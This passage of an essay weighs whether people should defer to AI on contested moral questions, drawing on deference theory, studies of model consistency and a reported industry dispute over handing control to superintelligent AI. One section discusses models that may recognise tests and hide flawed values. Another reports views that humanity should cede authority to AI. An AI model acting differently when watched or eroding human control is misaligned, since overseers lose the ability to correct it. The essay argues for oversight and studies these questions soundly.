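Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is much more ambitious. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, was concerned that the moral views of such a system's programmers might be badly wrong. He proposed that the system should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wished they were, and act on it. For example, someone who asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond would want box B if she knew the diamond was in box B, and a helpful system would take account of that.

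In Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, "coherent" means that the system would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed strongly, and not where they conflicted. The ways he thought the extrapolation could fail to give a clear result included spread, where the system might be unable to predict what someone would want, and muddle, where a person's wishes might contradict each other even after idealisation. He also wanted stopping the system from doing something to require less agreement than making it act.

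This is the only one of the proposals designed around the possibility that people would still disagree after thinking everything through. If better information and more reflection would lead nearly everyone to favour B, the system could give B the kidney even though most of today's survey respondents chose A. It would not decide the question if people would still split 53 to 47 under those conditions.

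Holding back makes sense for a system that might otherwise redesign society, but if it holds back from allocating the kidney, the hospital must use some other procedure or waste the organ. The proposal doesn't specify whether that procedure should be a surgeon's decision, a vote or a lottery, so even widespread disagreement among idealised people wouldn't establish that a human should choose.

People also have no direct way to check an extrapolation. If the system predicted that wiser people would all want something shocking, the prediction might reflect a moral truth or an error, and ordinary people would find it hard to tell which. Yudkowsky discussed letting a human see the predicted result and veto it, but not adjust it. He considered giving a human the last word because the programmers might have built the system wrongly, not because moral questions might lack answers.

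### One reason among others

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how much weight people should give to a machine that is more reliable than they are. The paper is about expert fields such as medicine and finance, but it helps show what moral deference would require.

Lange accepts that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities, because they are in a much better position than their users to know about some subject. One view, which he calls AI Preemptionism, is that users should then replace their own reasons with the machine's verdict, much as Raz says the parties to a dispute should do with an arbitrator's ruling. The argument is that if the machine has a record of being right more often than the user, mixing in the user's opinion seems likely to make the result worse.

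Lange has three objections. A machine with an excellent record can look infallible, so users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. It may also shape the information they see, which makes its mistakes harder to discover. And if it gives no reasons, a doctor who discards her own has none left. He therefore treats the machine's output as a contributory reason, which users add to their other evidence. In practice, they should defer unless one of four things is true:

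- The question falls outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange's view is closer to the one he rejects than it first appears, because a user who finds no exception defers. But users have to keep looking for exceptions, which should help them keep their skills. He also thinks few current systems meet his standard for an authority.

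The first exception seems to apply to nearly all contested moral questions. A hospital has a criterion for judging a program's survival predictions but none for judging its view that B has the better claim. On Lange's account, the hospital could therefore defer to a well-tested program about how many years B would gain, but would have no reason to defer to it about who should get the kidney. Lange doesn't discuss this case, but the conclusion follows naturally from his rule and is another form of McGrath's problem.

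Lange says that his account provides a purely epistemic case for human control, because someone has to notice when an exception applies. That is a good reason to have a check on the machine, but it's less clear that the check must be human. Another program might be better at spotting bias or a question outside the system's field, and Lange counts disagreement from another AI as a reason to stop deferring.

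### How people rate AI moral advice

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral explanations and advice from AI and from people. In the first of two studies, 501 participants preferred explanations of moral judgments written by one of OpenAI's GPT models to those written by other Americans. In the second, 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, his *New York Times* column.

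Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had found something similar in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). A representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They rated the computer's evaluations better than the human ones on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then told participants that a computer had written some of the evaluations and asked them to identify which, they did better than chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized the computer's evaluations by their higher quality.

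The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones would probably do at least as well. The results count against the view that machine moral advice is obviously shallow. But the studies measured only perceived expertise. A participant who rates advice as correct is comparing it with her own moral views, so McGrath's difficulty applies to 900 judges just as it does to one. Fluent or agreeable prose may also have raised the scores.

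The ratings for thoughtfulness may be more informative, because a reader can often tell that an answer has raised a point she had overlooked, even if she can't tell whether its conclusion is right.

### Expertise where there is no fact

If it is indeterminate whether A or B should get the kidney, there is no fact about who should get it for an adviser to know. Enoch's argument then fails for this choice, because deferring can't reduce the surgeon's risk of choosing the wrong patient. Indeterminacy equally weakens the case for trusting the surgeon's own judgment, since there is no answer for her to know either.

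Most real sets of decisions would include some questions with right answers and some without. The table uses the earlier example of a surgeon who is right 80 percent of the time and an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time, and applies those rates only to choices that have a right answer.

| Choices out of 100 that have a right answer | Surgeon's mistakes | Adviser's mistakes | Mistakes avoided by deferring |
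|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more indeterminacy there is, the less the hospital gains by deferring, but it has no reason to prefer the surgeon in any row. The hospital would also need a way to learn the two success rates, and McGrath's argument suggests it doesn't have one.

An adviser can be skilled at handling moral questions even when they have no answer. It might recognise that neither patient determinately has the better claim, which would stop a committee from searching for an answer that doesn't exist or mistaking its own preference for one. It could also find relevant considerations. It might point out that A has waited longer only because A's doctor referred him earlier, or that B's expected gain depends on a drug B can't tolerate. It could ask whether having a dependent should count at all, since counting it disadvantages people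 who have nobody to look after.

The surgeon can assess each of these points for herself. She doesn't need to know the adviser's record on moral questions, so McGrath's problem mostly disappears. Hills's objection disappears too, because the surgeon understands the choice better than before. The points are also still relevant if the choice between A and B turns out to be indeterminate. Much of the value of AI moral advice probably comes from raising points like these, which requires almost no moral deference in the strict sense.

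Relying on an AI's arguments requires some trust, even when a person can check each one. Suppose a surgeon is choosing between patients A and B, and a program finds five good points in favour of each but shows her all five for A and only one for B. She can check all six and still favour A because of what the program left out. A second program instructed to argue for B would help, as opposing lawyers do in court. But if both programs miss the same points, the surgeon may never learn of them.

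### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. The debate became hard to follow because journalists and critics mixed people's statements with what others believed those people thought.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. According to her paraphrase, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to keep control once AI is demonstrably better than they are at such things as curing diseases and averting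 disasters. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's earlier remarks are more varied. In a February interview with the *New York Times*, he favoured handing "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans, though he was not necessarily recommending this. In an essay that year, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

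In their published statements, the other executives opposed a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Wang also finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraints, and that he criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only remaining problem. He didn't say whether Meta was doing anything differently.

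Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to a trade in which people get a cure for cancer but "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the supposed agreement that AI will sideline humans the "silent consensus". His essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), published on 18 November as his own view and not OpenAI's, adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people in the industry share the consensus because they think it is inevitable, not because they think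 it is good. He said he despised it, but acknowledged that he could be wrong about where things are heading if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people. *Handing over humanity* (2026), by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, describes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who fits Ball's account. He says that rule by a benevolent AI isn't his preferred outcome but that he sees no alternative once superintelligence exists.

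Amodei answered Axios the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. He distinguished this from letting AI finish a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said his view on that was "mixed". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

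In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks. His remark about life-critical cases is consistent with his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. The picture in Amodei's essay of AI systems deciding whom to reward is harder to reconcile with that distinction, though he offered it only as a possibility.

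Amodei distinguishes governing from performing a task, and a kidney program would involve both. Calculating 10 + 5*w* + *d* for each patient is performing a task, and choosing *w* and *d* is governing on a small scale.

None of these reported arguments depends on moral questions lacking answers. Altman appealed to agency, and Amodei to legitimacy and self-determination, all of which would matter just as much if every moral question had a provable answer. The argument that Mills attributes to the other side depends on AI being *demonstrably* better, and its supporters cite the safety statistics of self-driving cars. There is such evidence about crashes, and a computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nothing comparable exists for whether society should reward effort or need. Even a perfect safety record would therefore not show that a machine should decide that question.

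### Values that nobody can yet verify

Another argument for human authority concerns the machine more than the question it is answering. AI companies train their models to have good values, but nobody can yet verify that the training has worked. A model might behave well in tests because its values are good, because it recognises that it is being tested, or because it has never met a situation in which its values would lead it to do harm. Until people can tell these explanations apart, they should keep the power to stop a model, correct it and undo what it has done.

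Anthropic's own assessments illustrate the problem. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what the developers intended, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models it covers. But the report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they get larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

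METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the company's safeguards or training had been shown to work. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

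If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, this reason for trusting them will weaken as they improve. People will be most tempted to defer to a model when it is much more capable than they are, and by then this reason will be gone.

The argument doesn't require anyone to think that a model's values are probably bad. Let *p* be the probability that they are seriously flawed. Suppose that human control over a model with good values costs 1 unit of value, because people sometimes block good decisions, and that a model with flawed values would do 1,000 units of harm, half of which human control would prevent. Control is then worth having if

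500*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true whenever *p* is more than about 0.2 percent. These numbers are invented, and a smaller possible harm would raise the threshold. With a harm of 10 units, for example, *p* would have to be more than about 17 percent.

This makes the safety argument strong for an AI system that runs a power grid or trains its own successor, and much weaker for the kidney formula, which has no hidden values. A neural network that ranked patients, however, could have learned to favour some group without anyone noticing. Amodei relies on the safety argument when he says, as The Straits Times reports, that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously.

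Even for the neural network, the argument mainly supports the power to inspect, suspend and replace the program. A surgeon who compares two patients at a time might not notice a bias that shows up only across thousands. Giving a patient a kidney is irreversible, so there is some case for pausing before each operation, but a hospital that audits its results and can switch the program off has most of the protection the argument justifies.

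The argument would no longer hold if researchers could reliably verify a model's values, including in situations unlike its tests and when the model has no sign that anyone is checking. A long record of good behaviour would help, but it wouldn't be enough if the model could detect that it was being watched. The argument may stop applying to some tasks long before others, since a small risk of flawed values is tolerable where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

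The argument for human control would also fail if that control stopped preventing harm. If a model's decisions became so complicated that people approved whatever it proposed, human approval would protect nobody, and the 500 units in the example would shrink towards zero. That would be a reason not to use the model for such decisions until people had a better way to check it. But if waiting would lead to many deaths, people might reasonably accept a risk that they would otherwise refuse.

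## How consistent people and models are on contested moral cases

Researchers can test whether a surgeon choosing between patients A and B makes the same choice twice, even though nobody can score that choice as right or wrong. They can also test whether her choice changes when someone rewords the case or tells it from another point of view, and whether a colleague would choose the same patient. Psychologists have long run such tests on people, and computer scientists now run them on language models. The two sets of results are hard to compare because the researchers have mostly used different cases and measures.

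### People who meet the same case again

The case of A and B comes from a survey that Boerstler and colleagues designed to find out how often people contradict themselves. They asked participants to make 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They showed six of the pairs repeatedly, changing the order of the patients and their features so that people would be less likely to recognise them. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but analysed only the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least half of the answers.

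A participant's stability is the share of times they chose whichever patient they chose more often. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, average stability was about 99 percent. On the three contested pairs in the larger study, which each person saw up to 20 times, it was 86 to 88 percent, and for A and B it was 86.4 percent. The measure runs rather high, since someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would average about 59 percent. Only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time on all six pairs.

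Still, most people seem to have had a view about A and B. The study's figures imply that two answers from the same person would conflict about a fifth of the time, compared with about half the time for answers from different people. The near-even split therefore comes more from people disagreeing with each other than from people being undecided.

Boerstler and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from another analysis. They trained a statistical model on each session's answers to predict that participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched on 79.6 percent of pairs, while predictions from models of different people matched on 73.4 percent. The researchers found this gap surprisingly small. But each session's model was trained on only 60 answers, while the models of different people were trained on all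 of each person's answers. Even for an invented participant who followed one rule perfectly, predictions from different sessions matched on only 88.6 percent of pairs. The comparison therefore probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering. When participants departed from their usual answer about A and B, they took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 when they kept to it. They wavered most when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. On the contested pairs, the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.54, but some of that correlation is built in because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same answers. They also point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick either one on different days without changing her mind.

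Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found similar instability in a different kind of case. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six stories and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They asked again about a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Depending on the story, 8 to 20 percent of people crossed from one side of the scale to the other, and they moved by 3.6 points on average, much more than a small shift around the midpoint.

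Changing your mind is not a defect if you have found a better reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to look for signs of this. New opinions based on reasons ought to last, but people who had changed their rating once were more likely to change it again. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness barely predicted who would change. Only 16 percent said they had changed their mind about any of the stories after thinking or talking about them, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the larger changes. Reflection therefore doesn't look like the main cause, though the evidence is not conclusive, since a person who thinks hard about a difficult case can be persuaded one week and unpersuaded the next. Some of the change may also be measurement error, if people take stories in an online survey less seriously than real decisions.

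People judge more consistently when they have a chance to notice their inconsistencies. In *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and then judged them again. In the first round, people gave different ratings to the two cases in 62 percent of pairs, counting differences as small as one point on a six-point scale. The average difference was about one point. In the second round, people reduced 63 percent of these inconsistencies and removed 46 percent of them completely.

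When people saw the paired cases on one screen, total inconsistency fell by 38 percent, compared with 23 percent when they saw the cases one at a time again. Asking people whether their answers had been consistent brought the reduction to 48 percent, but the extra ten points could be due to chance. People left 30 percent of the inconsistencies as they were and made 7 percent worse, and some recognised an inconsistency but didn't remove it.

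The difference from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's result is probably that people have little reason to compare an old answer with a new one after a week of ordinary life, but they do when they see two similar cases side by side. A surgeon who could see how she had decided a similar case last month would probably be more consistent than one working from memory, though she could also make the two decisions match by changing the better one.

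### Judges and models on legal cases

Legal cases offer the most direct comparisons, because researchers can give a model the same file that judges have already worked on. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o went by precedent regardless of sympathy, as did the law students who had taken part in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, but none worked.

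*Silicon Formalism* compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a driver injures a friend in an accident while giving them a lift. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges.

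This gap is remarkable, but the judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied, and that question had a correct answer. The experiment therefore resembles the comparisons of formulas with clinicians, where researchers could score both sides. It shows that GPT-5 was better at applying a legal rule, but it can't show how a model would behave when the law doesn't settle the case.

The choice-of-law experiment may also not show that half the judges were incompetent. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that judges in the experiment reached inconsistent outcomes and occasionally made factual or legal errors. If errors were only occasional, some of the other judges may have bent the law towards a result they thought fairer. Posner doubts that the model's rigidity is a virtue, since students share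 it, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. In a close call, he said, he would want "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about it. Posner thereby concedes that the human's choice may be no better than a coin toss. He wants a human anyway so that people can argue with the decision afterwards, which is closer to the argument from legitimacy than to any claim about indeterminacy.

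*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) comes closer to contested moral cases. It used stories in which applying the legal rule conflicts with doing justice in the particular case, and there is no agreed formula for how far a judge should depart from the rule. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, it compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models' decisions were far less noisy than the people's, but the models did not balance law against justice.

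These two findings may be connected. A decider who considers only one factor has less reason to waver than one who weighs two. A kidney program that ranked patients only by years of life would choose B every time, but it would be consistent only because it ignored A's longer wait.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences chosen by models with those chosen by judges, using the judges' average as a benchmark. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. The paper accepts that nobody knows the correct sentence, but infers that models which beat this standard are closer to "any plausible ground truth". That doesn't follow, because the correct sentence may be far from the average. Suppose three judges give sentences of 2, 4 and 6 years, and a model gives 3. The average is 4, so the model is 1 year away from it and the judges are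 1.3 years away on average. If the correct sentence is 6 years, however, the model is wrong by 3 years and the judges by an average of only 2. The result does establish that the models were less eccentric than the judges.

Models can also give inconsistent answers to legal questions about the meaning of ordinary words. Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested whether models could say how an ordinary English speaker would understand a legal text, and found their judgments unstable. At least one federal appeals judge has consulted a model on such a question, asking whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Whether a father who needs help with his shopping counts as a "dependent" is the same sort of question, so GPT-5's perfect score on choice of law is weak evidence of how consistently a model would classify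 borderline dependents.

### How easily models change their verdicts

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If a developer sets the temperature to zero, the model will give nearly the same answer every time. Consistency when the same question is repeated is therefore partly the developer's choice, and it reveals less about a model than it would about a person. Tests that change how a case is presented are more informative.

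The largest of these is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each story in eleven ways that were meant to keep the underlying conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault, giving 129,156 judgments.

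When given the same story three times, GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in 3.9 percent of cases, Claude in 6.2 percent, Qwen in 9.8 percent and DeepSeek in 13.4 percent. Small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is about what repetition alone would produce. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3 percent. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3 percent, and a first-person version without the forum's jargon flipped 21.3 percent. Both versions dropped the jargon, so the change in viewpoint may not explain the whole effect.

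The researchers also added short remarks designed to sway the verdict, which flipped 10.8 percent of judgments, though not always in the intended direction. In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him. A reader might take his confidence as slight evidence that he is overbearing, so the change isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is a large change for one sentence to cause.

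The instructions mattered about as much as the storytelling. In a sample of the unaltered stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message in which developers tell a model how to behave, changed 22.5 percent. When the researchers gave no instructions and inferred a verdict from the model's advice, 55 percent of verdicts changed. That figure is uncertain, because two people who sorted a sample of the advice into the same categories agreed only 66 percent of the time. The first two figures are more troubling for a hospital that wants to use a model, because a programmer might make either change without realising that it affects anyone.

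Four models that reason at length before answering (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude) still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested them. The researchers could read the reasoning of three of these models. Where it showed the models rechecking their conclusions under every set of instructions, the verdicts agreed across instructions 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent where it showed no rechecking. Rechecking seems to be a symptom of a difficult case, like the extra seconds that people took over A and B, and probably doesn't cause the instability.

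In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models can stick to a moral theory. They had models answer three related questions from the standpoint of a single school, such as utilitarianism, and translated the answers into formal logic to look for contradictions. In the worst cases, 78 percent of answer pairs were contradictory, while in others hardly any were. The models were small (Mistral-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B). The questions in each set also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable distinctions.

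*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes an attempt by researchers at Google DeepMind to remove this inconsistency through training. They took dilemmas from classic novels and had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight competing arguments about each. The model then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and was rewarded in training for writing arguments that won. The idea was that learning to argue better would also make the model judge better.

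On ambiguous dilemmas not used in training, swapping the order of the two options flipped 14.3 percent of the model's verdicts before training and 6.6 percent after. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, 7.5 percent of the time, up from 5.2 percent. It sided with the narrator no matter which party told the story about as often as before (44.0 percent, down from 45.3). Its accuracy fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent on a test that asked for the moral of a fable and had reference answers.

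The changes for the worse are small, and the researchers trained one small model once in each version of the experiment. But the rise in accepted framings also appeared when a larger model scored the same answers, and the pattern recurred in two variants of the training. The result was starker when the researchers simply showed the untrained model four well-chosen examples. Flips fell to 2.1 percent, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0 percent of cases. A hospital that tested a program only by swapping patients A and B on the screen would have rated this version highest.

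Changing a verdict can be reasonable when the case changes in a morally relevant way. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, altered dilemmas in ways that many people would think morally relevant, for example by making the person in danger a member of one's own family. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break a moral rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, whose judgments shifted by similar amounts. People responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to a reminder of the good consequences (8 points). Most models responded most to the consequences, though Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models tested, did not.

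### Models that rarely toss the coin

Models express indecision about close moral cases much less often than people do. Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on 14 pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. When the researchers added an option to flip a coin, people used it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less than people did. The models remained decisive when the researchers replaced the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or a request for more information.

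The weighted-score programs that Wang described share this failing. With language models, though, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that the format of the question contributes to it. Their models withheld a verdict in 21 percent of cases when not asked for one, and in 2 percent or less when told to choose from a list.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on choices that 132 people had made, including their choices to flip a coin. More than 60 percent of the models' indecisive answers came on choices where the person had been decisive, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the choices where the person had been indecisive. A program like this would regularly send the hospital committee cases that the people whose choices it was trained on didn't find hard.

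Even without the coin, the models' answers varied very little. On the original 14 pairs, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of the models' answers. Dickerson and colleagues take this as a sign that models hide reasonable disagreement, which it is if a single model is standing in for a population. But the human figure measures how much different people disagree, while the model figure measures how much one model's answers vary when it is asked repeatedly. A fair comparison would set a model's repeated answers against one person's repeated answers.

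In their most relevant experiment, the researchers used Boerstler and colleagues' pairs of patients and had each model answer 30 times. The models agreed with people on the easy pairs, but on the contested ones they often chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours after the operation, and less to waiting time, which would tend to favour B. The researchers conclude that these were stable differences in priorities, not noise.

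### What the figures can and cannot be compared with

| What varies | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repetition) | Boerstler and colleagues: about 1% of answers depart from the person's usual choice on easy pairs, and 12–14% on contested ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong: 8–20% of people change sides after a week | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva: 4–13% of cases get different verdicts in three runs |
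| Wording or order | The kidney figures above already include changes of order | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva: small edits flip 7.5%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues: reversing the options flips 14.3%, or 6.6% after training |
| Framing | *Fallible but improvable*: 62% of equivalent pairs get different ratings | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva: a change of viewpoint flips 24.3% |
| The decider | Boerstler and colleagues: answers about A and B split 53 to 47 | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva: two models disagree on 29% of cases on average |

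The figures for people and models mostly can't be compared across a row. The repetition figures look similar, at 12–14 percent for people and 4–13 percent for models, but the human figure is the chance that a single answer departs from the person's usual one, while the model figure is the chance that three answers fail to match. On the models' measure, people would be inconsistent roughly 30 percent of the time on A and B, and about 2 percent of the time on the easy pairs. The models' figures fall between these two, and they come from a mixture of easy and difficult disputes. So the models might be more consistent than people, or they might have had easier cases.

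People were far less consistent on the contested kidney pairs than on the easy ones. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, rewriting a story changed 8.9 percent of the models' verdicts that the other party was at fault, but 54.0 percent of their verdicts that nobody was. For all four models, rewriting was most likely to change the verdict on the stories where the model also gave different verdicts when asked repeatedly.

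In the kidney experiments, however, models often kept choosing the same patient from pairs that divided people almost evenly. Deciders seem to waver when the options are close by their own standards, and public controversy is only a rough guide to when that happens. Human participants whose weights clearly favoured one patient also tended to keep choosing that patient, no matter how much everyone else disagreed. A program that always chooses B over A may have weights that put B well ahead, so the hospital cannot tell from its consistency whether the choice has an answer.

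Inconsistent answers also don't show which kind of difficulty a person has. Someone might choose A on Monday and B on Thursday because they don't know the right answer, because the question is vague or because the options are on a par. These studies would collect the same sort of data in each case.

None of these studies reports how often the same person and the same model contradict themselves on the same contested pairs. Dickerson and colleagues came closest by putting Boerstler and colleagues' pairs to models repeatedly, but they compared the share of answers for each patient, not the stability of each decider. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't give their retold stories to people, so their results don't show whether a change of viewpoint would flip more or fewer than 24 percent of human verdicts. Sauter and Schirmer gave people and models the same dilemmas, but each person saw only one version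 of each dilemma, so the results show how groups shift, not how often individuals do. *Fallible but improvable* gave people a chance to repair their inconsistencies, but none of the experiments on models offered that chance in the same way.

The models in these experiments are also getting old. The newest large ones, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and most of the detailed figures on instability come from earlier models. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most companies kept more firmly to moral rules than older ones. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had two sizes of Gemma-4 judge which of two arguments was better. Where human opinion was nearly tied, reversing the order of the arguments changed the smaller model's preference 35 percent of the time and the larger one's 17 percent. Current models are therefore probably steadier than the table suggests when someone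 swaps the order of the options. It is less certain whether they are harder to sway by retelling the story, because the training that halved one kind of flip made the other problem slightly worse.

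## Whether consistency matters when there is no single right answer

Suppose a program choosing between two patients for a kidney picks B every time, while a surgeon facing the same choice picks A on Monday and B on Thursday. If B has the better claim, the surgeon made a mistake on Monday. If it is indeterminate who has the better claim, she made no clear mistake on either day, and it is harder to say what the program does better.

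### What to do when the answer is indeterminate

Williams surveys the possible answers in *Indeterminate Oughts*, using the example of the voter whose drunken words to Mary may or may not have been a promise. Telling the voter to keep her promises doesn't help. She needs what Williams calls a decision ought, meaning advice she can act on with the information she has.

One kind of answer treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. According to epistemicism, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, a father who only needs help with his shopping either is a dependent or isn't, and the hospital should treat the question like any other fact it doesn't know. If it is 50 percent confident that he is a dependent, it might give A half of the five points.

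Williams has doubts about this, partly because a small improvement doesn't seem to tip choices between art and homelessness. If someone were merely uncertain and rated the two options exactly equal, a small improvement to either one should tip the choice. Williams thinks a more promising version compares borderline cases to the open future. Nothing yet settles whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but it still makes sense to be uncertain about it.

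If indeterminacy is a kind of uncertainty, the choice should presumably go to whoever handles uncertainty best. According to Williamson, nobody can find the boundary in such cases, so surgeons have no special advantage at finding it.

A second approach revises logic. "This father is a dependent" might be neither true nor false, or both, or true to some degree. Suppose the rule awards five points when it is *true* that a patient has a dependent. Patient A gets nothing if the statement is neither true nor false, and five points if it is both. If it is true to degree 0.6, a rule that counts degrees would award three points. Each version gives a definite score, so careful wording can stop a vague word from making the whole decision indeterminate, though it helps less with deciding how much a year of waiting is worth.

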